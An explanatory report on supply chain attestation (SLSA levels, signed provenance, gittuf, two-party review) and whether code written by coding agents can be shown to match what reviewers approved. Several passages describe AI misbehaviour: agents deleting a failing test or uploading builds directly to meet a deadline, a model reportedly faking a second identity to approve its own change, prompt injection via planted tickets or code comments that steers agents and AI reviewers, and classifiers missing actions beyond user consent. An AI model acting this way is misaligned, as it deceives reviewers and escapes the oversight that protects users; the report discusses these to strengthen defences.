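# Can Supply Chain Attestation Verify That Agent-Written Code Matches What Was Approved?

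## The path from an agent's change to the software users run

The software supply chain is the series of steps between writing code and running it. People who install software seldom see these steps, so they have to trust that the file they receive contains the code that somebody checked. Software supply chain attestation replaces part of that trust with evidence that a program can check. The evidence consists of signed statements about who changed the code, which machine built it into a finished product, and what went into that product.

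Coding agents are AI systems that edit code, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. A person may look at an agent's change only once before release, when approving it. That approval does little to protect users if the software they run contains different code.

### One change, from proposal to installation

Suppose a company makes a small payment service that online shops install on their own servers to charge customers' cards. Shops complain that a charge fails permanently whenever the connection drops. The company asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent changes 40 lines of code and adds one entry to the list of dependencies, the outside software that the service needs. The entry specifies a library that handles retries, in version 2.3 or any later 2.x release.

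The code is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Saving work there creates a revision, a fixed snapshot of all the files. Much of the vocabulary for the next steps comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades source control and builds in separate tracks. SLSA's *Source* treats a branch as a name that can point to different revisions over time, so "main" may point to one revision today and a newer one tomorrow.

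The agent works on its own branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring its changes into main. The hosting service shows the reviewer a diff, which displays the lines added and removed. The reviewer reads the 40 lines and the new dependency entry, finds nothing wrong and records an approval. The service merges the change, and main now points to a revision that includes it.

The build platform, a service that turns source code into finished files, then fetches the revision, downloads the retry library and everything it depends on, and runs the build instructions. The result is an artifact, the file that the company ships. Here it is a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. The platform uploads the image to a registry, a catalogue that maps a name and version, such as "payment-service 1.8", to a particular file. In the last step, deployment,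 a shop's server requests that version from the registry, then installs and starts the file it receives.

Most of these handovers use names such as main, 2.x or version 1.8, but the reviewer approved specific contents. In SLSA's model, a registry resolves a changeable name to an unchanging file, and whoever can alter that mapping decides which file the shops get.

### Five matches between approval and installation

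The claim that what shipped is what the reviewer approved combines five claims, any one of which can fail while the other four hold. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework of the same name for signing each step of a supply chain. It explains that protecting each step separately is not enough, because an attacker can alter the output of one step before the next step picks it up.

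The revision that the repository stores has to match what the reviewer saw. This *review match* fails if the agent pushes another edit after the approval and the approval still stands. It also fails if the display hid part of the change. In SLSA's example, an image file is altered, and the reviewer sees only that binary data changed and can't judge the new contents. SLSA's highest source level therefore requires that the reviewer be shown clearly what accepting the change would produce.

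The platform then has to build the same revision that was approved. A build can start from an experimental branch, or from a copy of the repository that someone else controls, and still produce a working payment service. In SLSA's public example of a broken *source match*, an attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its stated source code.

Even when a build starts from the right revision, the inputs it declares have to match the inputs it uses. The agent's dependency entry accepts any later 2.x release, so the build may pick up a version of the retry library released an hour after the review. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a chapter of a guide to the build tool Bazel, explains that declaring a dependency does not prove which bytes the build fetched, and that a list of exact versions does not cover a file that a script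 downloaded during the build. The *input match* also fails when someone tampers with the build itself. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted a program on the build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build.

After the build, the published artifact must match the build's output. If this *publication match* fails, a careful review and build don't protect users. In the Codecov case, the attacker skipped the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly. SLSA rates this kind of upload as the most direct threat in its catalogue because it is the easiest to carry out.

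Last, the published artifact has to match the one that the shop installs. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe how attackers broke into a web server of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and sent people to a modified disk image. Every package inside the image was signed, but the image did not match the checksums on the site, which are short values for checking a download. Because the image wasn't verified, the attackers assembled a network of a hundred hijacked machines within a couple of hours. The checksums could reveal the broken *installation match* only to users who compared them with the file.

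All five matches can hold for software that harms its users, because they establish only that users run what the reviewer approved. SLSA cites SpySheriff, a malicious product sold as anti-spyware. Delivering it unaltered would not have helped its buyers. SLSA also does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them or miss a well-disguised flaw.

### Digests and signatures

Checking a match means comparing two sets of bytes, often on different computers and months apart. A digest makes the comparison cheap. It is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of almost any size. Suppose one file contains the words "hello world" and another contains "Hello world". As stored data the two differ by a single bit. CiphersOnline's *SHA-256 Hash Generator* lists their digests under SHA-256, a common hash function:

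| Contents of the file | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08a52e52d7da7dabfac484efe37a5380ee9088f7ace2efcde9 |
| Hello world | 64ec88ca00b268e5ba1a35678a1b5316d212f4f366b2477232534a8aeca37f3c |

The digests don't show that the files are nearly the same. Changing one character in the agent's 40 lines would change the digest of the payment service's revision just as thoroughly. Comparing digests therefore detects any difference, but doesn't show what the difference is or whether it matters.

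The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, specifies how SHA-256 computes a digest. The function pads the data, splits it into 512-bit blocks and processes them in order, updating a running value. The final 256-bit value is the digest. There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. The function is useful because it is computationally infeasible to find two such files or to construct a file that fits a given digest. This protection can fail with other functions, and SLSA warns that attackers can craft a malicious file with the same digest as a harmless one under MD5, an older function. SLSA recommends choosing a secure function such as SHA-256.

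A digest alone doesn't show where a file came from. An attacker who replaces the payment service's image on a download page can also replace the digest printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem with a pair of keys. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes how the signer computes the data's digest and combines it with a private key, which only the signer holds, to produce the signature. Anyone can recompute the digest from the data they received and check the signature against the signer's public key. The check fails if the data has changed or if a different private key made the signature.

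A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. NIST states that the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. Anyone who steals the key can produce signatures that pass every check.

A signature placed directly on the payment service's image means very little by itself. It might show who made the image or that the image passed some test, and the signer and verifier have to agree in advance on which. An attestation is a signed statement that makes the meaning explicit. For example, the build platform might sign a statement that it produced the image with digest A from the revision with digest B. This kind of attestation is called build provenance.

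The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. SLSA describes a platform that runs several builds on one machine, where a malicious build waits for a harmless one to start and then swaps the harmless build's source files. The platform still records the source that the harmless build was supposed to use, so the record is false even though its signature is valid.

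A true statement can also prove less than a reader assumes. VirtusLab notes that a build record naming a source revision does not prove that anyone reviewed the revision or that its code is benign, and that a successful build does not prove that anyone approved the release. *Artifact attestations*, GitHub's documentation for its signing feature, similarly warns that an attestation links an artifact to its source and build instructions but does not guarantee that the artifact is secure. It adds that generating attestations brings no security benefit until somebody verifies them.

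### Why an agent changes the problem

Each of the five matches can fail even when people write all the code, but an agent changes who is in a position to break them. In *The Unverified Developer*, a talk on coding agents in software pipelines, Tibrewala (2026) says that these agents read existing code, write across many files, install packages, run terminal commands and keep memory between sessions.

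The session that produced the 40 lines may therefore also have edited the build instructions. BoostSecurity, a security company, notes that these instructions usually sit in the same repository as the code, so a new revision can change how the build behaves. An edit to instructions in the repository appears in the diff, and the digest of the approved revision covers it. But a reviewer focused on card charges may well overlook one changed line in a build file.

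Credentials are harder to deal with because the agent needs some access to push its branch, and the same session may hold a token that can start a release or upload to the registry. An upload with that token produces no diff for anyone to review. If the session can also reach a signing key, a false record signed with that key will pass verification. An agent with access to the code, the build platform and releases could substitute different software on its own and keep all the records consistent. When different people control each of these, that would probably take more than one of them.

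A lone human developer at a small company often has the same access as the agent. The agent differs in that text can redirect it and it produces changes quickly. Tibrewala cites a finding by Apiiro, a security vendor, that developers with AI assistance save three to four times as many changes as their peers. Apiiro sells products for this problem, so the exact multiple deserves some caution, but reviewers who have more changes to check can give less attention to each.

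SLSA also defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. Agent-written code meets that definition only if a person reviewed it. If the payment service's code doesn't match what was reviewed, the chain starts without human judgement, however good the later records are.

### Accident, steering and the agent's own conduct

Released software can differ from the approved change by accident, without an attacker or a misbehaving agent. The agent might push a small correction a minute after the approval, or start the release from its own branch instead of main. Torres-Arias and colleagues observe that an honest mistake can let a product reach users with steps missing. Language models are also prone to naming packages that do not exist, an error few people make. Tibrewala puts the rate at about 20% for open models such as CodeLlama and about 5% for GPT-4, all of which have long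 been superseded. An attacker can exploit this error by registering an invented name and filling the package with malicious code.

An outsider can also steer the agent by planting instructions in a ticket, document or code comment that the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A planted ticket might lead the agent to replace the retry library with a lookalike after the reviewer has approved the change. The outsider needs no password, because the agent uses the access its session already has. Tibrewala adds that if an agent keeps memory, one poisoned document can also affect later work.

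The agent's own conduct covers cases in which nobody planted anything and no step malfunctioned. If the company wants the release by Friday and one test keeps failing, the agent might remove the test from the build instructions after the approval, or build the image itself and upload it directly. Whatever the agent's motives, this counts as its own conduct if the step served the task as the agent pursued it and the people responsible had not allowed it.

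Comparing digests exposes the mismatch in all of these cases if the records have not been falsified. Accidents don't involve forgery, so the records at SLSA's lowest build level help to catch mistakes even though they are trivial to forge. To catch a steered agent, or one that oversteps by itself, the record has to be produced on a machine, and signed with a key, that the agent's session cannot reach. The same barrier works against both because they have the same access.

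Investigators need different evidence to find out afterwards which of the two it was. SLSA traces software back only as far as its source, and the agent's session comes before that. The records could show that a shop's image differs from the approved revision, and perhaps at which handover the difference arose, but not whether a planted ticket caused it. Tibrewala recommends recording the model version, the prompt, the retrieved context and the agent's tool permissions so that investigators can reconstruct how the code was produced.

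## Tying an approval to one exact version of the code

A pull request can still change after the reviewer of the payment service approves it. The agent may push another edit, or a colleague's work may reach main first. The approval protects the shops only if it refers to a fixed set of files and somebody can check later that main moved to exactly that set.

### What an approval has to name

Git, the version control system that most projects use, stores each revision as a commit. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a commit contains the digest of a "tree", which represents every file and folder, and the digests of the commits before it. The commit's own digest therefore covers the files and their whole history.

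The reviewer often cannot approve the digest of the commit that ends up on main, because that commit does not exist yet. The hosting platform creates it during the merge, and since a commit includes its creation time, nobody can compute its digest in advance. Yelgundhalli and colleagues solve this problem in gittuf, their open-source security tool for git. The reviewer signs a record containing the branch name, the revision the branch currently points to, and the digest of the tree that the merge should produce. Software can compute the tree's digest beforehand because the tree contains no creation time.

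For the payment service, the approval would mean "main may move from revision A to a revision whose files have digest T". If the agent pushes another edit, the merged files no longer have digest T, so the approval doesn't apply. If a colleague's change lands first, main no longer points to A and the reviewer has to approve again. Naming A also prevents anyone from reusing an old, valid approval to move main back to code that lacks a recent security fix.

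Busy projects struggle to meet this strict requirement. SLSA gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour, which leaves each reviewer about a minute before the comparison goes stale. Such teams collect approved changes on a buffer branch, called a "merge train", and later merge the batch into main. SLSA accepts this practice if the platform attests that the result equals the approved changes applied in order, with nothing added or removed. That still ties main to the approvals, but nobody has reviewed or approved the combined result, and two changes that are harmless separately may interact badly.

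An agent that commits after each attempt may leave a dozen commits on its branch, but the reviewer sees only the net difference from main. SLSA describes an attack in which one commit adds malicious code and the next removes it. The malicious code doesn't appear in the diff, but an ordinary merge brings both commits into main's history, and a developer's machine can still retrieve the bad one from there. SLSA's remedy is to squash the change, which means the platform turns the reviewed difference into a single new commit and leaves out the intermediate ones.

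### The four source levels

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added the Source Track, which grades how an organisation manages a branch. A level applies only from the revision at which the organisation adopts it.

At Level 1, SLSA requires version control with a permanent identifier for each revision and a readable display of changes to plain text. An approval can then refer to a specific revision by its identifier, but anybody with enough access can still rewrite the branch.

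Level 2 protects the history and adds source provenance, which is signed evidence of how each revision came to be on the branch. The platform must record who moved a branch and when, and may move it only to a revision that descends from the current one. Without that restriction, an attacker could publish a release from a malicious revision and then erase the revision from main. Tags, the names that projects give to releases, must not move at all. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a build helper that about 23,000 repositories used. The attacker used a leaked token to point almost all of the helper's existing tags at one malicious commit. Projects that fetched the helper by tag then ran code that wrote their secrets into build logs.

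At Level 3, the platform also enforces the organisation's rules on protected branches and publishes evidence that it did so. The payment company might require every revision on main to pass its tests. SLSA lets the organisation choose the rules but requires it to document what each one means.

Only Level 4 requires review. At that level, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, either as author and reviewer or as two reviewers. A Level 3 revision can therefore have a clean history and passing tests although nobody has read it, so a buyer can't infer from the "Level 3" label that a second person reviewed the code.

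### What Level 4 demands of an approval

The approval has to cover the final revision. If a reviewer accepts 40 lines from an agent and the agent then adds another, somebody must review the addition. SLSA describes an attacker who sends a colleague a harmless change, gets it approved and then replaces the contents. The platform can defend against this by cancelling approvals whenever the proposal changes. But coding agents can push many small corrections, and if each one requires a new approval, a tired reviewer may begin to approve without reading.

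An approval also applies only to the repository and branch where it was given. Suppose the company first tries the retry code on an experimental branch that handles only test cards. A reviewer there may reasonably accept shortcuts that would be dangerous with real customers' money, so moving the same code to main requires another review. In SLSA's example, an attacker copies a repository, has an accomplice approve a change in the copy, and proposes the "reviewed" change to the original project. The original project's reviewers still have to review it. SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from main.

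Finally, reviewers must see clearly what accepting the change will do. This rule is the hardest to enforce with software, because the digest covers the stored bytes while the reviewer judges what appears on a screen.

### When the screen and the file differ

In *Trojan Source* (2021), Boucher and Anderson showed that the code a reviewer sees can differ from the code that gets compiled. Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters that switch the direction of text for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In source code, these characters can make a line appear in a different order from the one the compiler processes. Text that looks like a comment may run as code, or a security check that looks active may be part of a comment. Boucher and Anderson also described letters from different alphabets that look identical, which can make two different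 functions appear to have the same name.

Soon afterwards, GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain these direction-changing characters, the Rust compiler began to reject them by default in comments and text, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, added a warning for them. A warning only works if somebody notices it, so an automatic check that blocks the merge is safer. If the company enforces such a check on main, it becomes one of the rules that can be recorded in Level 3 evidence.

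Large generated files are also hard to review. When the agent adds the retry library, a package manager may rewrite hundreds of lines in a lock file, a machine-made list of exact dependency versions. GitHub folds many generated files by default, so the reviewer has to open them, and few people read such a file line by line. An optional SLSA control, intended for organisations of every kind, calls for a full comparison and rules out a notice that only reports that a file changed. But a reviewer can be shown hundreds of lines without understanding them. Regenerating the file on a separate machine and comparing the result would probably help more.

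Reviewers can't read binary files line by line. SLSA requires a readable display only for plain text and recommends one for other formats, for example by rendering an image or showing where a compiled file came from. It also warns against trusting file names. If a project exempts documentation from review, an attacker could name a malicious program help.md, and the rule would let it through unreviewed.

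### What happens when a control lapses

Required review is a setting, so an administrator could turn it off for main, push a change and turn it back on a minute later. Anyone who checked the settings afterward would see only that review was required.

SLSA therefore requires "continuity", which means an organisation may claim a control only from a particular starting revision, and only if the control has applied to every change since. Suppose the company starts requiring review in March, but somebody disables the requirement on 9 June while one change goes through. The company can no longer say that it has reviewed every change since March, and its claim restarts at the next reviewed revision.

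However, the next revision on main still contains whatever entered during the lapse, unless somebody has removed it. A reviewer who approves a later change sees only what that change adds, so a correct approval in July doesn't check the code from 9 June. A verifier (any person or program that checks the evidence) therefore needs to know the start date as well as the rule.

SLSA allows one exception, for content that an organisation must delete for legal or privacy reasons. Git computes each commit's digest partly from the earlier ones, so such a deletion changes the identifiers of all later revisions, and old approvals and attestations no longer match them. SLSA's trial software for GitHub has a suggested special role that may bypass the history rules for this purpose. According to its documentation, nothing technical stops people from using the role for something else, so its use needs monitoring.

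### Source provenance and the verification summary

Source provenance is the detailed record. SLSA leaves the format to each platform because platforms work differently, but SLSA's trial software suggests what the record could contain. For the agent's change, it might show that the reviewer's account moved main from revision A to revision B at 14:05 on 3 November, and that tests had been required since March and review since June. The platform has to create the record when the branch moves. A reconstruction made months later would be much weaker evidence.

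Few users want to interpret such records from several platforms. A source verification summary reduces them to a signed verdict in a standard format. A shortened summary for the payment service, with the reasons that SLSA gives for checking each field, might look like this:

| Field | Value | What checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | the company's hosting platform | accepting a verdict from an unknown issuer |
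| Revision | digest 3f7c…a91e | reusing a summary of other code |
| Repository | payment-service | accepting a copy that somebody else controls |
| Branch | main | accepting code from an experimental branch |
| Result | PASSED | accepting a revision that failed the policy |
| Levels | SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3, ORG_SOURCE_TESTED | assuming controls that were not in force |

The prefix ORG_SOURCE_ marks a property the company defined itself, so "tested" means only what the company's documentation says. The verifier also decides in advance which issuers to trust and up to which level. It may accept one platform's summaries up to Level 3 and another's only up to Level 2, even if they list a higher level.

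The summary has no field for how long the controls have applied, though SLSA lists one as a possible later addition. A branch that adopted its rules last week can therefore produce the same summary as one that has kept them for three years, and the difference appears only in the provenance. The format's list of permitted level values also stops at Level 3, although the track has four levels. A verifier that needs evidence of review should therefore agree with the issuer on how a summary will show it.

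### Whom the verifier has to trust

When the hosting platform issues the evidence, the verifier trusts the platform's software, administrators and signing keys. SLSA notes that administrators can bypass a project's rules, change how the platform behaves and access its signing secrets. In one SLSA scenario, an employee alters the server so that it sends malicious source code to one build platform and the normal code to everybody else. Reviewers looking at the repository would see nothing wrong. Platforms can publish answers to SLSA's assessment questions or hire an outside auditor, but either way the verifier relies on a judgement about the platform and can't check the branch independently.

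Attackers have exploited this dependence. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs*, an intruder took over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a version of Linux, in June 2018 by using a reused password. The intruder removed the real developers and pushed commits containing commands to delete files. Those commits stayed at the tip of the main branches for eight to ten hours. Branch rules could not help because the intruder held the administrator role that controlled them. In March 2021, attackers put two malicious commits on the PHP programming language's server under the names of two of its developers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. The project's investigation pointed to a compromise of the server, and neither developer's account appeared to have been compromised.

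The false names required no skill, since git lets anybody enter any author name and email address. Signed commits fix this problem, because an impostor lacks the named developer's private key. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, examined 60 popular repositories over five years, excluding commits from bots or GitHub's website. Only about 10% of the commits had a verified signature, with 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects. They excluded website commits because GitHub signs those itself. A "Verified" badge on such a commit therefore depends on trusting GitHub, since a compromised server could alter the edit and still produce the badge.

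Even if every developer signed every commit, the verifier would still need to know whose keys are authorised. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes how Guix, a package manager, handles this by keeping a list of authorised keys in the repository itself, so anybody can check a copy offline, even years later. But git does not sign branch names, so a dishonest server can point main at an older commit, or at one from another branch, and every signature will still be valid.

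gittuf closes this gap with a signed log of every movement of a branch or tag. Each entry gives the new commit and links to the previous entry, so nobody can quietly drop or reorder entries. A policy, stored in the repository and signed by several owners, might require two of three named developers to agree before main moves. One of them signs the approval record described earlier and another signs the log entry. Anyone with a copy can replay the log and check each step against the rules that applied at the time. An attacker who controls the server, as in the PHP case, could add an entry but could not sign it with an accepted key. Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested this on repositories as large and busy as those of Git and Kubernetes. It added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each push.

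Verification still depends on trusting the owners' first set of keys, which the verifier either gets through a separate channel or accepts on first contact. It also depends on there being too few dishonest or hacked key holders to meet the required number. Yelgundhalli and colleagues set aside the case where a server keeps showing an old but consistent copy, because they expect developers to notice when they talk to each other. That seems right for a team, but an automatic build platform could miss the problem because it has no such conversations.

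Both approaches attribute code to the wrong author if a coding agent can use a developer's signing key or logged-in session. Requiring a second signature helps only if the agent cannot use the second key. Publishing the agent's records somewhere permanent does not help if the records may already be false. In *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, Santos (2026) stored digests of such records on a public blockchain and states that this proves when the records existed and in what order, but not that they are true.

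gittuf offers a GitHub app that records approvals as attestations, so reviewers can keep using the website. This brings back some trust in the platform, because the attestations depend on GitHub correctly reporting who approved. The merge button is also a problem, because GitHub holds no key that a gittuf policy recognises. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* argues that hosting platforms should hold such keys and sign log entries when users merge. Users could then keep merging as they do now, and outsiders could check the platform's actions.

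### Where source attestations are available

GitHub does not appear to issue SLSA source attestations as a standard feature. *Strengthen your supply chain with code-to-cloud traceability* (2026) presents GitHub's artifact attestations as a way to reach a level in SLSA's separate Build Track. GitHub's immutable releases, described in *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025), come closer to source attestation because they lock a release's tag and files after publication and add a signed attestation. The lock would prevent tag changes like those in the tj-actions attack, but immutable releases don't show whether anybody reviewed the code. A community list in CNCF TAG Security's *Securing the Source Code* names only gittuf as a tool for attesting protected branches, and no hosting platform. gittuf is in beta, and its developers recommend using it alongside existing protections.

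The other route is source-tool, SLSA's trial add-on for GitHub. After each push to a protected branch, an automated job checks which rules are active, signs the provenance and a summary, and stores both in the repository. *Reducing the Risk of Source Tampering with SLSA* (Hennen, 2025) presents the tool as reaching Source Level 3 without special support from the platform. For Level 4, the tool checks five GitHub settings, including whether new commits cancel old approvals and whether somebody must approve the latest push. These checks show that the rules were on, but not that the reviewer saw an accurate view of the change.

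ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, still described the tool as a proof of concept in July 2026. The tool's published mapping follows a June 2025 draft in which provenance began at Level 3. The final specification requires provenance from Level 2, so a level number reported by the tool may not match the final specification. ppkarwasz, a developer who proposed the related GitHub actions for use at the Apache Software Foundation, calls them experimental and says they produce provenance for Level 2.

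Apache Commons, a family of Java libraries, has prepared a shared workflow that attests every push to its protected branches and release tags. As ppkarwasz explained to a colleague there, the workflow adds a reliable date to each commit, which ordinary git history lacks, and records whether rules against deleting or rewriting the branch were active. Approval is separate from this attestation, and in September 2026 OpenSSF Scorecard (2026), an automated check of open-source projects, found approvals for 1 of 30 sets of changes in the repository for which the developers wrote the workflow.

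## Who can approve an agent's code, and what the approval shows

The payment company can now tie an approval to the exact files that reach main. A shop relying on that approval also needs to know who gave it, but the record shows only the account that was used. The account might belong to a colleague who read all 40 lines, to the engineer who launched the agent and skimmed the result, or to a second agent.

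### Trusted persons and trusted robots

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Other people may suggest changes or comment on them, but can't approve them. A coding agent isn't human, so it can't be a trusted person.

SLSA has a separate category for software, called the trusted robot. This is automation that the organisation allows to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase no single person can influence. The organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a rule, for example by letting it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories.

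The specification's catalogue of threats, however, recommends removing exceptions to review rules because attackers can exploit them. In one example, an attacker takes over a robot that may submit generated files without review, and SLSA's remedy is for two people to review those files, "ignoring the robot". The payment company could therefore exempt its agent, follow the written requirements and apparently still claim Level 4, while keeping an exception that the catalogue recommends removing. Anyone relying on a Level 4 claim should ask which robots are exempt.

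In a post on drafting the Source Track, SLSA (2025) reported that the community had postponed requiring two-party review because members could not agree on including it. The drafters returned to it because it is the strongest control against many ways of slipping bad code into a repository. They placed it at the top level because small projects find it very hard to meet, and a project with a single maintainer can still reach the three levels below. The definitions do not allow a lone maintainer to use an agent as the second party.

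### Counting the people behind one change

Both parties at Level 4 must be trusted persons. The table applies this rule to the retry change, assuming the company hasn't exempted its agent.

| Arrangement | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|
| The agent uploads the change from its own account and one employee approves it | No, because only one trusted person has agreed |
| The agent uploads the change and two employees approve it | Yes |
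| The engineer who launched the agent uploads the change and a colleague approves it | Yes by the wording, though perhaps only the colleague has read the code |
| The agent uploads the change and the engineer who launched it approves it | No, because one person controls both accounts |
| The agent uploads the change, and a second agent and one employee approve it | No, because the second agent doesn't count |

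The arrangement with an engineer and a colleague is the least settled. The rule refers to an "uploader", so an engineer who submits the agent's work under their own name fills that role even if they wrote none of it. Two trusted persons must also have "agreed to" the change, but SLSA doesn't specify whether launching an agent and passing on its output counts as agreement. An engineer who writes the code knows the change from having made it, and a colleague then checks it independently. If an agent writes the code, the colleague may be the only person who has looked at it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's work. The payment company could ensure that two people review the code by requiring the engineer to review it before uploading it, or by asking for two reviewers besides the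 engineer.

If the engineer approves a change that the agent uploaded, the hosting platform may count their two accounts as two parties. SLSA treats this as a known attack, in which somebody who controls a robot account proposes a change through it and approves the change from a personal account. To prevent this, the organisation can keep track of everyone who can both review code and direct a privileged bot, bar bots from contributing and reviewing, or require more human reviews whenever a bot is involved. An agent could also try this attack itself. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the model used a false second identity to vouch for its own change.

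A review by a second agent doesn't count as a review by a second party. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a system in which each kind of evidence can support only certain claims. For example, a passing test can't establish that a human with authority approved something, and a language model's review can't establish that the reviewer was organisationally independent. Koch accepts that a reviewer starting without the first agent's conversation may be less biased towards that agent's conclusions. But the same engineer may have launched both agents, and both may run on the same model.

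### Whether a coding agent can be a trusted robot

An exemption would let the agent's code reach main without two people approving it, so it matters whether the agent fits the definition of a trusted robot. The definition covers the robot's identity and codebase. This makes sense for a conventional bot, because its code largely determines what it does. If nobody can change that code without a second person, it is hard for anyone to repurpose the bot.

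A coding agent's behaviour also depends on its model and on the text it reads, so someone can redirect it by planting instructions in a ticket, without tampering with its login or code. The agent still meets the definition if it is read literally, but not if the definition is meant to stop one person from controlling what the robot submits. The definition doesn't mention models or prompts, so each organisation has to choose a reading, and the stricter one seems safer.

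SLSA's questions for assessing a hosting platform suggest one test for a robot, which is whether a well-protected build platform produced it from source that itself met Level 4. A company could apply this test to the program that runs the agent. The company would learn little about the model inside, because the model's behaviour comes from training and two reviewers can't read it line by line.

The phrase "explicitly defined contexts" sets a more practical limit on exemptions. The payment company might exempt an agent from review if it only regenerates a lock file, because a separate machine can check that work. No such check exists for an agent that takes open-ended requests from customers' tickets, so its changes should go through review.

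### How carefully people approve

Even two trusted people may click "approve" without looking. Some of the clearest measurements of this concern a smaller kind of approval, the permission that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can request before it runs a command. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 they accepted 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

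Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

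The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. The experiment tested commands rather than pull requests. A reviewer reading a pull request may pay more attention than someone dismissing the fiftieth prompt of the day, but a subtle flaw in 40 lines of code is harder to spot than an obviously destructive command. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. The decline over a session is still a warning for teams that require a fresh approval after every small correction. The payment company could learn more by inserting known, harmless flaws into some proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch.

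Agents also give reviewers more to read. Osmani reports figures from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams, covering 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Pull requests from agents were 51% larger on average. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone, and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI group. Osmani points out that both companies sell products in this market. A rise as large as the one in review time is hard to dismiss, but the Faros comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes on the same teams.

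A Level 4 rule would have stopped the unreviewed merges. But it would not have given the reviewers more time, and some might have met the rule by approving code without reading it. The signed record would look the same whether or not they had read the code. SLSA also does not address collusion between two trusted persons. An organisation can require additional or more senior reviewers, but each extra reviewer adds less protection than the one before.

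Even a careful approval may cover less than a shop assumes. The specification recommends that reviews cover at least the code's security-relevant properties, and SLSA presented this as a way to spare reviewers arguments over things like variable names. A reviewer could therefore approve the retry code after checking that it doesn't leak card numbers, without checking that it charges each customer only once.

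### What an AI reviewer adds

AI reviewers can read every change, and they don't tire. More than one in five reviews on GitHub already involves an agent, according to figures Osmani cites. He also reports Anthropic's disclosure that an AI review tool raised the share of the company's internal pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. Nearly half of the pull requests still didn't get a substantive review, and the low error rate doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed.

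In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, the classifier performed just as well late in a session as early on. It did worse on real incidents, letting through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It might, for example, treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. These errors are worrying because approving a change depends on judging what somebody agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

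AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code. Osmani argues that if one model writes code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three may confidently make the same mistake, especially if they belong to the same family. He also describes an experiment that seems at first to suggest the opposite, in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

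The tools look for different things, which is a good reason to run more than one. But the experiment counted only what they flagged, so a flaw that all four missed would not appear in the results. The experiment also suggests that approval from one AI reviewer is weak evidence. Whichever tool the payment company chose, the others would probably have raised many more points, though some would have been false alarms.

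Planted text is a more serious problem, because whoever writes a malicious change also writes what the reviewer reads. A human would find it odd if a code comment contained instructions to approve the change, but an AI reviewer might follow them. Defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded against its three newest models with a safeguard classifier switched on. The success rate was 5.83% against an OpenAI model with a similar safeguard. However, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack in which text scattered through a library's source code made agents from both companies run an attacker's code while checking the library's security. One of those agents used Claude Sonnet 5, which was among the three Anthropic models tested, so a new attack could still succeed against a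 model that resisted every attack in a fixed set.

Anthropic protects its classifier partly by withholding the agent's explanations and the contents of files the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. The classifier still receives the user's requests and the agent's commands. A code reviewer can't have the same protection because it has to read the code.

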